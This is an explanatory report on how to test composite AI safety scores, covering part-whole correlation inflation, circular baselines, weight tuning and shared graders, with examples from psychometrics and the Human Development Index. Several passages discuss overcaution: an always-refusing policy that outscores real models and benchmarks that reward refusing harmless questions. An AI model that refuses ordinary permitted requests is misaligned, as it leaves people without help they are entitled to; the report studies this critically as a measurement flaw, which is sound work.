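# Independent baselines for composite AI safety scores

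## Composite safety scores and the comparisons used to test them

A composite AI safety score is a single number that combines several measurements of how safely an AI model behaves. These measurements, called its components, usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, with a rule or a second AI model to grade the replies. According to Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, benchmark results shape pre-release evaluations and procurement guidelines, yet people rarely audit what the scores measure.

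A composite safety score can rank models even if its inputs are random numbers, so the ranking alone does not show that the score carries information about safety. To find out whether it does, a reader has to compare the score with something else, called a comparator. Most of the difficulty is in choosing a comparator that could show the score to be wrong.

### Building a composite

The procedure for building a composite score predates its use on AI models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, divides it into ten steps, from defining what is measured to presenting the results. For AI models, the main steps are choosing the components, orienting them so that higher means safer, putting them on one scale, weighting them and combining them.

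This example uses five invented models and four components. Refusal is the share of openly harmful requests that a model declines. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around those refusals, and the second column gives the share that work. The privacy column gives the share of probes that extract personal data, and honesty is the share of factual questions that a model answers truthfully.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed | Privacy probes that succeed | Truthful answers |
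|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 20% | 12% | 55% |
| B | 94% | 30% | 4% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 8% | 75% |
| D | 82% | 10% | 20% | 65% |
| E | 78% | 40% | 24% | 80% |

A composite score depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, reports an average over five benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues examined the four datasets in it that deal with harmful requests and found that three had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Almost every model passes almost every item in those three, so they do little to distinguish the models. The fourth, HarmBench, has a pass rate of 0.67 and accounts for most of the separation between models.

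Before scores are combined, they must be oriented so that higher means safer. Two columns in the table count failures, so they need subtracting from 100. Model D, with 10% of jailbreaks succeeding, gets 90% for jailbreak resistance. Sometimes it is unclear which direction is safer. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward refusing harmful requests, while a third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers tested whether the three belong together using correlation, which runs from +1 (models that do well on one test do proportionally well on the other) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (models that do well on one do badly on the other). The average correlation among the three was −0.18, but it was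 +0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard's scores were reversed.

The flipped version is much more internally consistent, but it measures strictness, because a model now gains points by refusing to answer innocent questions. Whether that makes the model safer is a value judgement that can't be made from correlations.

Next comes scaling. A common method, min-max scaling, gives the worst model on each component 0 and the best 100, and spaces the rest in between. Refusal varies by only 20 percentage points in the example and jailbreak resistance by 50. One point of refusal therefore becomes five points on the new scale, while one point of jailbreak resistance becomes two. With equal weights, the composite is then the plain average of each row:

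| Model | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Honesty | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 65 |
| A | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| D | 20 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| E | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 35 |

The order depends on these choices. Averaging the oriented percentages directly, without scaling, puts A first with 80.25 against 80 for B and moves D ahead of C. Keeping the scaling but using a geometric mean, the fourth root of the four values' product, makes the whole score zero if any value is zero, so A drops from second place to a three-way tie for last.

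In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) scored twelve models with a four-part composite that uses min-max scaling and a geometric mean. The scaling automatically gives the best model on each part a score of 100. Two of the parts correlate at 0.996, so the composite in effect counts attack success twice. Pal offers the result only as a description.

Equal weights have this kind of problem too. According to the OECD handbook, "weights are essentially value judgements", and that includes equal ones. In the invented example, refusal and jailbreak resistance both concern declining harmful requests, so that behaviour arguably accounts for half of the score. A high correlation between components doesn't prove double counting, however, so someone has to examine what they measure. In one of the handbook's examples, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated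 at 0.88 but might still describe different things.

### A composite for real models

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, built a composite score for ten models, four closed and six with downloadable weights. They started from seven indicators: capability, robustness to a single jailbreak attempt, robustness to a hundred attempts, resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy, transparency and auditability. The values came from model cards, company safety reports and independent benchmarks, which used different test protocols.

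The composite score ranges from 0.428 for Phi-4 to 0.775 for Claude Opus 4.5, and a plain average of the six indicators other than capability gives the same lowest and highest scores. Four of the six concern the model's behaviour, while transparency and auditability concern what the developer discloses. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades companies. A company can document a model well even if the model is easy to jailbreak.

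Mixing behavioural and disclosure indicators in one score visibly affects the comparison between models. Gemini 3 averages 0.695 on the four behavioural indicators, and Mistral Large 3 averages 0.655. Including the two disclosure indicators changes these averages to 0.687 and 0.547. Gemini 3's lead grows from 0.04 to 0.14 with no change in either model's behaviour.

Some data are missing, and Ulurmak and Kurban flag 13 of the 70 base cells (ten models by seven indicators) as estimated. Five of these are capability values, which the composite excludes, and the other eight are included in it. Grok 4 has the most estimates. All four of its behavioural values are estimated, so its position is not based on any directly reported measurement of behaviour.

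A separate table in the paper tracks where values came from and labels 27 cells as estimated. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the two sets of labels as distinct, but judging by that table, the count of 13 may understate how much of the composite is indirect. For robustness to a hundred attempts, the same table lists a reported value for only two of the ten models.

The OECD handbook calls for a measure of reliability for every filled-in value, so that users can see how much these estimates affect the result. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend such checks but don't report any. They say that the table is not a ranking and argue for reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately, which seems right given the Gemini and Mistral figures.

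### Three comparisons

People usually test a composite safety score by comparing it with a trivial policy, a simpler rival measure, or an outside criterion. It is easy to mistake a good result on one comparison for a good result on another. The trivial policy and the rival measure are baselines, whose scores the composite has to beat to justify its use. An outside criterion is a separately measured outcome or behaviour that the composite should track.

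A **trivial policy** gives the same response to every prompt. For example, a program that always replies "I can't help with that" refuses every harmful request, resists every jailbreak and leaks nothing, but it also answers no factual question, so it gets zero for honesty. With values capped at the ends of the 0–100 scale, it scores 100, 100, 100 and 0, an average of 75, which is ten points above the best of the five invented models. This comparison tests whether a system can earn a high score without distinguishing one prompt from another. In this example it can, so the score needs repair before anyone ranks models by it. A low score for the program would have ruled out this shortcut but little else.

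In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 on the benchmark's headline metric. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

A composite safety score can be tested against an outside criterion, such as harmful incidents in ordinary use. Suppose that reviewers who never saw the test results count these incidents over six months and find 3 per million conversations for model A, 5 for C, 6 for B, 9 for D and 14 for E. The composite ranked the models B, A, C, D, E, safest first. A rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree by replacing each value with its rank and correlating the ranks. It suits composites because their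 points have no natural unit. Here it is 0.7, counting fewer incidents as safer.

The five models in this example are hypothetical, but a correlation of 0.7 across five real models would also be weak evidence, because five is very few. Wang and colleagues at first found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores on seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

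Comparing the composite with a simpler measure tests whether it is worth the extra effort. The refusal rate, one of the composite's four components, ranks the invented models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and its rank correlation with the incident counts is 0.9. This is higher than the composite's correlation, though the same caution applies because there are only five models. Which measure is more useful depends on how well each one tracks the incident counts, not on how closely the two agree with each other.

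The composite needs to have incremental validity, which means that the refusal rate and the composite together predict incidents better than the refusal rate alone. This improvement has to appear on AI models that were not used to fit the predictions. A composite can correlate strongly with a criterion and still add nothing if the simpler measure already contains all the useful information.

If more capable models tend to get higher safety scores and also to finish more of their users' tasks, safety scores and task success will rise together, even if capability is the only link between them. Partial correlation controls for this by removing from each measure what capability can predict, then correlating what is left.

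Wang and colleagues controlled for capability using ranks. Their capability measure was the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and it had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on a set of multi-step retail tasks. After this adjustment, none of the three safety scores they checked had a detectable association with task success; the strongest had a magnitude of 0.23. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only associations of roughly 0.62 or more, so they may well have missed moderate ones. The adjustment also leaves out skills that MMLU and GPQA don't measure, such as planning and tool use.

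### Comparators computed from the score

Each of these comparisons could have produced evidence against the composite. The refusing program might have scored low or high, and the incidents might have fallen in any order.

Suppose the publisher sorts the five invented models by their composite scores, labels A and B "strong", C "moderate" and D and E "weak", and reports that the scores agree closely with these safety tiers. The two would agree even if all the test results were random numbers, because the tiers are computed from the composite. A comparator computed this way cannot test the composite.

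Ulurmak and Kurban state the same condition more generally. They write that detecting a gap between a proxy score and the target it stands in for requires an outside measure that is "not merely a transformation of the proxy". They add that reusing the same test items or the same judge can also create apparent agreement, because the two measurements share errors. For example, if one grading model marks both the jailbreak test and the incident reports, and it tends to pass harmful replies that are politely worded, a model that writes such replies will look safe on both, and the two results will seem to confirm each other.

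## Why a score agrees with a comparator built from itself

Across the five invented models, refusal correlates at 0.94 with the composite score. The correlation is this high because refusal itself makes up a quarter of the composite. When the composite includes only jailbreak resistance, privacy and honesty, the correlation drops to 0.23. The 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that the composite is sound or that the refusal rate could replace it.

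The correlation between a total and one of its parts is called a part-whole correlation. It tends to be positive even when the data are random, and a short calculation gives its expected size. The derivations and worked figures below are this report's own, except for numbers credited to a named source.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to validate a new benchmark is to show that it agrees with established ones, and that there is no standard procedure for showing this. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covers more than 40 benchmarks and shows that overlooked choices of method can change the result significantly. If the established measure is an average that already includes the new benchmark, the overlap alone will raise the agreement.

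### How much agreement the overlap produces

Variance is the average squared difference between a set of values and their mean. The covariance of two variables is the average, across models, of each model's difference from the mean on one variable times its difference from the mean on the other. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances.

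Suppose a composite T is the sum of k uncorrelated components, each with variance 1. (Averaging instead of summing makes no difference, because correlations don't depend on scale.) The covariance of component 1 with T is its covariance with itself, which is 1, plus its covariances with the other components, which are all 0.

The variance of T follows from a general rule that *Purely analytic composites* (2026) uses to study weighting: the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Here the covariances are zero, so the variance of T is k. This gives

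correlation of one component with the composite = 1/√k

That is 0.50 with four components and 0.45 with five, the number of benchmarks in HELM Safety. This agreement is not evidence about safety, since columns of random numbers would produce it too.

The same steps work for a comparator made of m of the k components. Its covariance with the composite is m, because each of its components also appears once in the composite, and its own variance is also m. The correlation is therefore m / (√m × √k), or √(m/k). A baseline that uses three of a composite's four components correlates with it at 0.87 on random data. A publisher who drops one of four benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.87 between the short and full versions may have found no relationship between the benchmarks.

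*Subscale/total correlations* (Evans, 2021) gives the same formula for questionnaires and checks it by simulation. Evans generated random answers to 12 unrelated items for 5,000 imaginary people and grouped the items into three subscales of four. The formula gives a correlation of √(4/12), or 0.577, between each subscale and the total. The simulated correlations were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, while the subscales' correlations with each other were between −0.01 and 0.01.

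These formulas assume that every component has the same spread. If one of five uncorrelated benchmarks has three times the standard deviation of the others, its correlation with their sum is 3/√13, or 0.83, while the correlation for each of the others is only 0.28. HarmBench accounts for most of the separation between models on HELM Safety's harmful-request datasets, so it should agree well with an unscaled average even if it is a poor measure of safety.

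Components of real composites usually correlate with each other to some extent. Let every pair correlate at r. The covariance of component 1 with the composite becomes 1 + (k−1)r, and the variance of the composite becomes k + k(k−1)r. The part-whole correlation is then

(1 + (k−1)r) / √(k + k(k−1)r)

which simplifies to √((1 + (k−1)r)/k). For four components and r = 0.3, this is √(1.9/4), or 0.69.

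Leaving component 1 out of the total shows how much of the 0.69 is due to the overlap. Its covariance with the sum of the other three is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the variance of that sum is 3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. The correlation is therefore 0.9/√4.8, or 0.41. The table repeats this calculation with four components for other values of r.

| Correlation between components | Component included in the total | Component left out |
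|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The inflation is worst when the components are least correlated with each other. If they all measure nearly the same thing, leaving one out of the composite barely changes its correlation with the composite. But a composite safety score typically mixes different behaviours, such as privacy and honesty, so its part-whole correlations can be badly inflated.

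Equal weights don't produce equal influence when some pairs of components correlate more than others. *Purely analytic composites* makes this point about standardised components (those rescaled to have the same variance). Suppose three components correlate at 0.6 with each other and the fourth correlates with none of them. With equal weights, each of the three correlates with the total at 0.80, and the fourth at 0.36. The three have higher correlations partly because each also correlates with two other components of the total, so it would be a mistake to drop the fourth as a weak indicator on this basis.

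Hospital statisticians have a formula that counters this by giving less weight to measures that correlate highly with others. Applied to the same four components, it gives weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 1, and all four then correlate equally with the total, at 0.65. This equality also results from how the total is constructed. *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation* (2022) reports that the formula can also produce negative weights. A transplant centre would then lose points for doing better on a measure.

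### Leaving the part out

Psychometricians, who study how well psychological tests work, have long corrected for this inflation in single questions by correlating each question with the total of the others. The test-analysis program Lertap does this automatically, according to *Part-whole inflation* in its manual, which describes the inflation as minimal for long tests but noticeable for tests of about 30 items or fewer. By the formula above, one of 30 uncorrelated items correlates with the total at 0.18. Composite safety scores often have fewer than ten components, so their inflation is considerably larger.

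Researchers often skip the correction for subscales, even though a subscale makes up much more of the total than a single question does. Evans admits that he had always skipped it too and could find no good reason for doing so. He suspects the practice became common because SPSS, a popular statistics package, made the correction easy for single items.

One objection to leaving the part out is that doing so discards information. *Optimal Weighting for Exam Composition* (2018) raises this objection about a method that weights exam questions by how well they predict a student's overall score. Because the overall score includes the exam, the paper reports the calculation both with and without the exam in that score. Including it gave better predictions in most cases, with one exception for a midterm, and the weights barely changed.

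I expect overlap alone to produce the better predictions, because the questions' marks are then used to help predict themselves. The objection has some merit, because a total that excludes refusal is narrower than the original score. But that narrower total is the right comparator for testing whether refusal agrees with the other components.

Subtracting one score from another can also create overlap. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* discusses this problem in studies that correlate patients' starting scores with their recovery, defined as the final score minus the starting score. Even if the starting and final scores are unrelated, starting score and recovery correlate at about −0.71. This is the two-component case of 1/√k with the sign reversed. A similar calculation on AI models would tend to show the models with the lowest safety scores on the first test improving most on the second,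 even if the scores on both tests were random.

Dividing two unrelated safety scores by the same capability score could also make them agree. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* describes a result that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1897: if three unrelated variables have the same spread relative to their means, dividing two of them by the third makes the results correlate at around 0.5.

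### A questionnaire that agreed with its own total

*Development and validation of Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) provides a case with enough detail to check. The questionnaire measures how inclined Chinese medical students are to think critically. Students rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 18 items, such as "Seeking evidence". The items form three subscales: open-mindedness, systematicity/analyticity and truth seeking.

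The subscales correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.69 and with the total at 0.85 to 0.90. Wang, Sun and colleagues took the higher correlations with the total as a sign that the subscales share a construct. They reported this as evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

However, the subscales' higher correlations with the total follow from their lower correlations with each other. The three correlations between subscales average 0.659. Putting this into the formula with k = 3 gives √((1 + 2 × 0.659)/3), or 0.88, which is also the average of the three reported correlations with the total.

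The formula assumes equal spread, but the paper gives the number of items in each subscale and the standard deviations among the medical students, which allow a closer check. They produce correlations with the total of 0.898, 0.882 and 0.855, compared with the 0.901, 0.882 and 0.851 that Wang, Sun and colleagues reported.

So the comparison with the total added no new evidence, and it could hardly have come out differently. When k subscales all correlate with each other at about r, the square of a subscale's correlation with the total is about the average of 1, for its correlation with itself, and k−1 copies of r. That average is above r whenever r is below 1, and the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number. Each subscale will therefore always correlate more strongly with the total than with the other subscales.

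Part of the 0.88 reflects real agreement among the subscales. Three unrelated subscales would have correlated with the total at 0.58. These correlated more strongly because students who rated themselves highly on one subscale tended to do so on the others. Each subscale still correlates at about 0.70 to 0.75 with a total that leaves it out. But students rated themselves on every subscale in one form, so the agreement could reflect critical thinking or a general habit of giving flattering answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that social desirability may affect the ratings.

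A different group, 289 medical undergraduates, completed both the new questionnaire and an established Chinese adaptation of the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory. The new subscales again correlated with each other, at 0.61 to 0.69, but the totals of the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.028. With usable answers from about 280 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.14, so anything more than a weak relationship is unlikely. Both questionnaires have subscales for open-mindedness and truth seeking, but the open-mindedness pair correlated at −0.044 and the truth-seeking pair at −0.003.

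The near-zero result may be due to a problem with the established questionnaire rather than the new one. The established questionnaire's self-confidence subscale correlates at −0.56 with both its truth-seeking and maturity subscales, so its total adds together parts that partly cancel out. The result shows that the two questionnaires' totals don't measure the same thing, but not which of them, if either, measures critical thinking. An independent comparator can reveal a problem with a score, but it has to be a good measure itself.

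The journal version, *Development and validation of the critical thinking disposition inventory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), leaves out the correlations between subscales and total. It instead gives each item's correlation with the sum of the other items, which ranges from 0.53 to 0.69. It still reports the 0.028. The article calls the evidence for agreement with the established instrument "modest", which seems generous because the three new subscales together explain only 3.3% of the variation in the established total. It also says that the researchers had no external measures, such as academic or professional performance.

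*The Menopause Rating Scale (MRS) scale*, a review of a symptom questionnaire, makes a similar comparison. The three subscales were meant to correlate much less with each other than with the total, but the gap was smaller than hoped. In the European sample of 4,246 women, the correlations between subscales were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, for which the formula gives an average correlation with the total of 0.83. The reported values were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which also average 0.83. The review correctly concludes that the subscales are less independent than intended, but this already follows from the correlations between subscales.

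### When the overlap hides a useful score

Overlap can also make a useful composite look worthless when researchers test its incremental validity by adjusting for a simpler baseline. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* sets out the usual argument that a measure is useful if it still correlates with an outcome after such an adjustment. This argument does not imply that a measure is useless if the correlation disappears.

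Suppose an outcome, such as freedom from harmful incidents, correlates at 0.8 with component 1 and at 0 with components 2, 3 and 4. The components have equal variance and don't correlate with each other. The composite is the sum of all four, and the baseline is the sum of components 1 to 3.

The composite correlates with the outcome at 0.8/√4, or 0.40. The baseline does slightly better, at 0.8/√3, or 0.46, because it contains less irrelevant material. The two scores correlate with each other at 0.87, as derived earlier. The top line of the formula for a partial correlation is the composite's correlation with the outcome, minus the product of the other two correlations:

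0.40 − (0.46 × 0.87) = 0

This value is exactly zero when computed from unrounded numbers. The composite is the baseline plus component 4. Removing the baseline also removes the useful signal in component 1 and leaves only component 4, which can't explain the outcome.

| Score | Adjusted for | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (components 1 to 4) | nothing | 0.40 |
| Baseline (components 1 to 3) | nothing | 0.46 |
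| Composite | components 1 to 3 combined | 0 |
| Composite | components 2 and 3 combined | 0.57 |

The zero shows that adding component 4 to the baseline does not help predict this outcome. But the composite is still related to harmful incidents, with an unadjusted correlation of 0.40. Adjusting for components 2 and 3 alone raises the correlation to 0.57, because it removes noise and keeps the useful component.

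Crutzen and Peters (2023), in *The regression trap*, describe the same problem in research on behaviour change. Psychologists often use regression to estimate how strongly each of several attitudes or beliefs relates to a behaviour while holding the others constant. Crutzen and Peters argue that if two of these attitudes or beliefs overlap in meaning, holding one constant removes part of the other.

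One of Crutzen and Peters's examples concerns people's intentions to take ecstasy. Intention correlated at 0.75 with attitude to the drug, 0.69 with the perceived norm (perceived social pressure), and only 0.34 with perceived control over the behaviour. Yet in a regression on all three, control had the largest coefficient, 0.58, against 0.44 for attitude and 0.24 for the norm. Someone who chose a campaign's target by the largest coefficient would pick the factor with the weakest correlation with intention. Crutzen and Peters still recommend regression for measuring how much a set of predictors explains together, which is what incremental validity is about.

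It can also be hard to say what remains of a measure after the adjustment. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) regard this as the method's most important and least appreciated danger in *The Perils of Partialling*, which draws its examples from research on aggression and psychopathy. In the worked example, the answer is easy because only component 4 distinguishes the two scores. With real benchmarks, removing an overlapping score might leave a mixture of measurement error and some narrow, unnamed skill.

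*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) reports a comparison of this type on real data. A composite that added four component scores to an overall satisfaction score correlated with customers' own ratings at 0.65. Dropping the weakest component gave 0.66, and the overall score alone did about as well. The paper concludes that the components add no predictive power but can still help explain what drove a rating. Both can be true because sessions with a high overall score tended to score highly on every component. The components may well carry much of the same information about customers' ratings as the overall score, and a test of what they add to that score would not show this shared information.

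Adjusting for the baseline can move a correlation away from zero as well as towards it. If the outcome and baseline stay the same but the composite consists of components 2, 3 and 4, its correlation with the outcome is zero before adjustment and −0.47 after. Among models with the same baseline score, a high value on components 2 and 3 means a low value on component 1, which is the one that predicts the outcome. A reader who saw only the adjusted figure would think that models with high composite scores were more dangerous.

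Epidemiologists have found that adjusting for the wrong variable can exaggerate an effect too, though through a different mechanism. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points without adjustment and by 13 with adjustment for smoking. In the simulation, education reduced smoking and smoking raised the risk, so the adjustment removed a protective part of education's effect. If education had worked entirely through smoking, the adjusted effect would have been zero.

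### The average score as a baseline

A publisher could also set the baseline at the average composite score and report which models beat it. At least one model always will, unless every score is the same. The differences between the scores and their average add up to zero, so if any model is below the average, at least one other must be above it.

The five invented models average 52. B, A and C score above the average, while D and E score below it. If every score fell by 20 points, the average would fall to 32 and the same three models would still be above it. Replacing the scores with the arbitrary numbers 12, 71, 33, 90 and 44 gives an average of 50, with two models above it.

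Even the share of models above the average means little. If nine models score 60 and one scores 10, the low score pulls the average down to 55, and nine of the ten models beat it.

A stricter version counts only models that are far from the average. *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation* describes researchers flagging transplant centres whose care deviates from the national average. This can be a sensible way to choose which centres to inspect first, but scores drawn at random from a bell curve also produce outliers. About 5% lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off at that distance would flag around 10 out of 200 centres even if the composite measured nothing. Testing whether the flags mean anything requires comparing them with an outcome that isn't part of the composite, such as deaths in later years.

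## What makes a baseline independent

A baseline is independent of a composite score if nothing about how the two are built forces them to agree. Five conditions prevent most problems. The baseline and the composite should share no inputs, and they should use different graders or answer keys. Researchers should not tune either score on the data that will later test it, and neither score's scale should depend on which models are being compared. Researchers should also choose the baseline before they see the results. An outside criterion, such as a count of harmful incidents, has to meet the same conditions.

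### No shared inputs

The UN Development Programme introduced the Human Development Index in 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. The index averages life expectancy, education and income per head, with equal weights. Critics soon called it redundant because it ranked countries much as income did.

McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004), in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, review the dispute over whether the HDI adds information beyond income. McGillivray himself had argued in 1991 that for many groups of countries it added little. Across 119 countries, he found that the first HDI had a correlation of 0.859 with the logarithm of national income per head, and a rank correlation of 0.889. He and Howard White later set two correlation thresholds for redundancy, 0.90 and 0.70, and judged the 1990 and 1991 indices redundant by both. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh acknowledge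 that these thresholds are arbitrary.

Income is one of the HDI's three components, so part of its 0.859 correlation with income was guaranteed. The older Physical Quality of Life Index gives some idea of the correlation without this overlap, because it combines life expectancy, literacy and infant mortality but leaves out income. In 1979 Larson and Wilford found that it correlated with income per head at 0.496 across 150 countries, or 0.766 on ranks, and they called that index redundant too. The two studies used different countries and different health and education measures, so the overlap can't account for the whole gap between 0.766 and the HDI's rank correlation of 0.889.

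The OECD handbook covers this problem in its step on links to other variables. It warns that composites often include an indicator that people later correlate them with. For example, some sustainable-development indices contain GDP, and the handbook advises removing it from the composite before running any correlation.

That advice is easy to apply to the HDI. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh publish the 2002 correlations among the index and its three components, which are enough to calculate how income correlates with the other two components alone.

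| Countries | Income and the whole HDI | Income and the HDI without income |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| High HDI | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Medium HDI | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Low HDI | 0.57 | 0.23 |

For all countries together, much of the criticism that the index is redundant still holds. But the share of variation that income doesn't explain doubles, from about 15% to about 31%. Quoting the 0.92 correlation therefore makes the index look considerably more redundant than it is.

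Within the three groups the correlations fall much further, and McGillivray and Noorbakhsh take such low correlations as a sign that no single component can replace the index within a group. This defence is itself circular, because the UNDP sorts countries into the groups by their HDI. Among countries with the same HDI, one with a higher income must do worse on health or education, so the sorting pushes the correlations down. Grouping by region would avoid this. The opposite error is also possible. The OECD handbook notes that correlations across very different countries tend to mislead, and it limits its own example to OECD members.

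*Is the Human Development Index Redundant?* (Cahill, 2005) found that indices with only two of the HDI's three components correlate very highly with the full index. According to Cahill, the HDI is therefore either robust to its weights or largely redundant. Some of the agreement comes from overlap. Even if the three components were unrelated, an average of two would correlate at 0.82 with an average of all three.

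The economist Amartya Sen, whose work on human capabilities the UNDP used to justify the index, replied differently. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book that draws on his writing from 1999, accepts that income and other measures of welfare often rise together. But it argues that correlation "does not justify dropping important dimensions in assessing progress", because a measure of progress also has to work for the notable exceptions.

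Sen's reply and the redundancy charge can both be right, because the charge is about how much the index adds to a ranking of today's countries and the reply is about what the index should cover. McGillivray himself wrote that his result did not make social conditions irrelevant. Similarly, refusal and privacy might correlate at 0.9 across every AI model released so far, and a composite of the two would add little to the refusal rate. But a developer could still release a model that refuses harmful requests and leaks personal data, and only a score with a privacy component would reflect the leak.

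Overlap between AI benchmarks can be hard to see because they reuse each other's prompts under new names. Pal used attacks from JailbreakV-28K, a bank of 20,000 text-only jailbreak prompts. Each prompt is tied to one of the 2,000 harmful requests in RedTeam-2K, some of which came from an older benchmark, AdvBench. A composite that includes AdvBench therefore shares prompts with a baseline made from JailbreakV-28K.

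Sharing prompts can also be the right design. Pal gave twelve models plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside jailbreak templates, to isolate the effect of the templates. The two tests ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Because the two tests shared requests and a judge, this correlation is weaker evidence that a plain test could replace a separately built jailbreak test.

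### No shared selection or tuning

A brain scan yields far more measurements than anyone can analyse in detail, so neuroscientists usually select a region that seems to respond and study that. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for selecting the region and studying it with the same data. Common analyses of this type produced apparent effects from pure noise.

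A simulation by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how selecting a region and testing it on the same data can create a false difference. The simulation selected a region that responded more strongly to one experimental condition than to another. In that region, the response to the first condition also appeared stronger than the response to a third (p < 0.01), even though the simulation had set the true difference to zero. This happened because the selection favoured places where the measured response to the first condition was high by chance. When separate data defined the region, the false difference disappeared.

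*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers find no overall change in neurons' firing rates after a manipulation, so they split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The neurons that started low then appear to have become more active. Chance alone can produce this pattern, as it can with starting scores and recovery after a stroke.

The weights are the most tempting part of a composite score to tune. The OECD handbook points out that choosing suitable weights can maximise or minimise a composite's correlation with an outside measure. In the example with five invented models, the equally weighted composite had a rank correlation of 0.7 with safety in use, as measured by incident counts. Giving refusal half the weight and the other three components a sixth each puts the models in the order A, B, C, D, E and raises the correlation to 0.9.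 Putting all the weight on honesty lowers it to −0.7.

The publisher could report 0.9 and a critic could report −0.7 from the same test results and incidents. Neither figure would be much help in predicting how well the score will work on the next model.

If the components and the criterion are unrelated, normally distributed random numbers, k components with weights tuned for the best fit will still explain, on average, k/(n−1) of the criterion's variation across n models. With four components and ten models, that is 4/9, or 44%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.67. With twenty models it is still 21%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.46. Many composite safety scores cover about that many models.

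The weights should be chosen on one set of models and tested on another, with the two sets drawn from different model families where possible. If the second set contains slightly newer versions of models in the first, the test data are only nominally new. The same rule applies to choosing components, dropping outlying models and picking cut-offs, since each of these can raise a correlation even if the weights don't change.

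Tuning the composite can also make a baseline too easy to beat. If a publisher fits four component weights to the incident counts and then compares the composite with the refusal rate on the same models, the composite has an advantage unrelated to safety, because a refusal rate has no weights to fit.

### No shared grader or reference

Suppose a company checks whether its hiring test predicts performance at work by asking managers to rate new staff. If the managers have seen the test scores, their ratings may partly reflect those scores. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, which means that a score has influenced the measure used to check it. In AI evaluation, the contamination usually comes from a shared grader or the reference answers.

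*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) reports an undocumented rule in a benchmark for spotting personal information in text. The benchmark has 24,939 prompts in six languages. Two annotators marked nearly every prompt separately, and the production pipeline then issued one set of reference answers. When the annotators disagreed and the pipeline did not send the prompt for a further pass, it kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases.

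The annotators' markings can be scored as if each annotator were a system being tested. The score is usually F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed items and false alarms. A separate expert had also marked the text of 2,628 prompts from scratch, so Kulshreshtha and colleagues could score the same annotators' markings against different references.

| Reference and prompts | First annotator's lead over the second | 95% interval |
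|---|---|---|
| Issued reference, 2,628 prompts | +2.83 | +1.57 to +4.01 |
| Expert reference, same prompts | −0.12 | −1.15 to +0.92 |
| Issued reference, 135 prompts where it copied neither annotator | −0.09 | −4.52 to +4.51 |

The first annotator's lead disappears on the 135 clean prompts, but the interval there is wide enough to include the original lead of +2.83. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call this check inconclusive. The expert reference is better evidence because it covers all 2,628 prompts and its interval excludes a lead of that size. The 2.95-point drop between the two references also has a fairly narrow interval, from 1.97 to 3.87.

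This is limited evidence about AI models, because the scored outputs were human work and nobody has measured how much the choice of reference would change models' scores on this benchmark. But the mechanism would apply to models too. A model that followed the same conventions as the first annotator, for instance on whether a title is part of a name, would gain points for the match.

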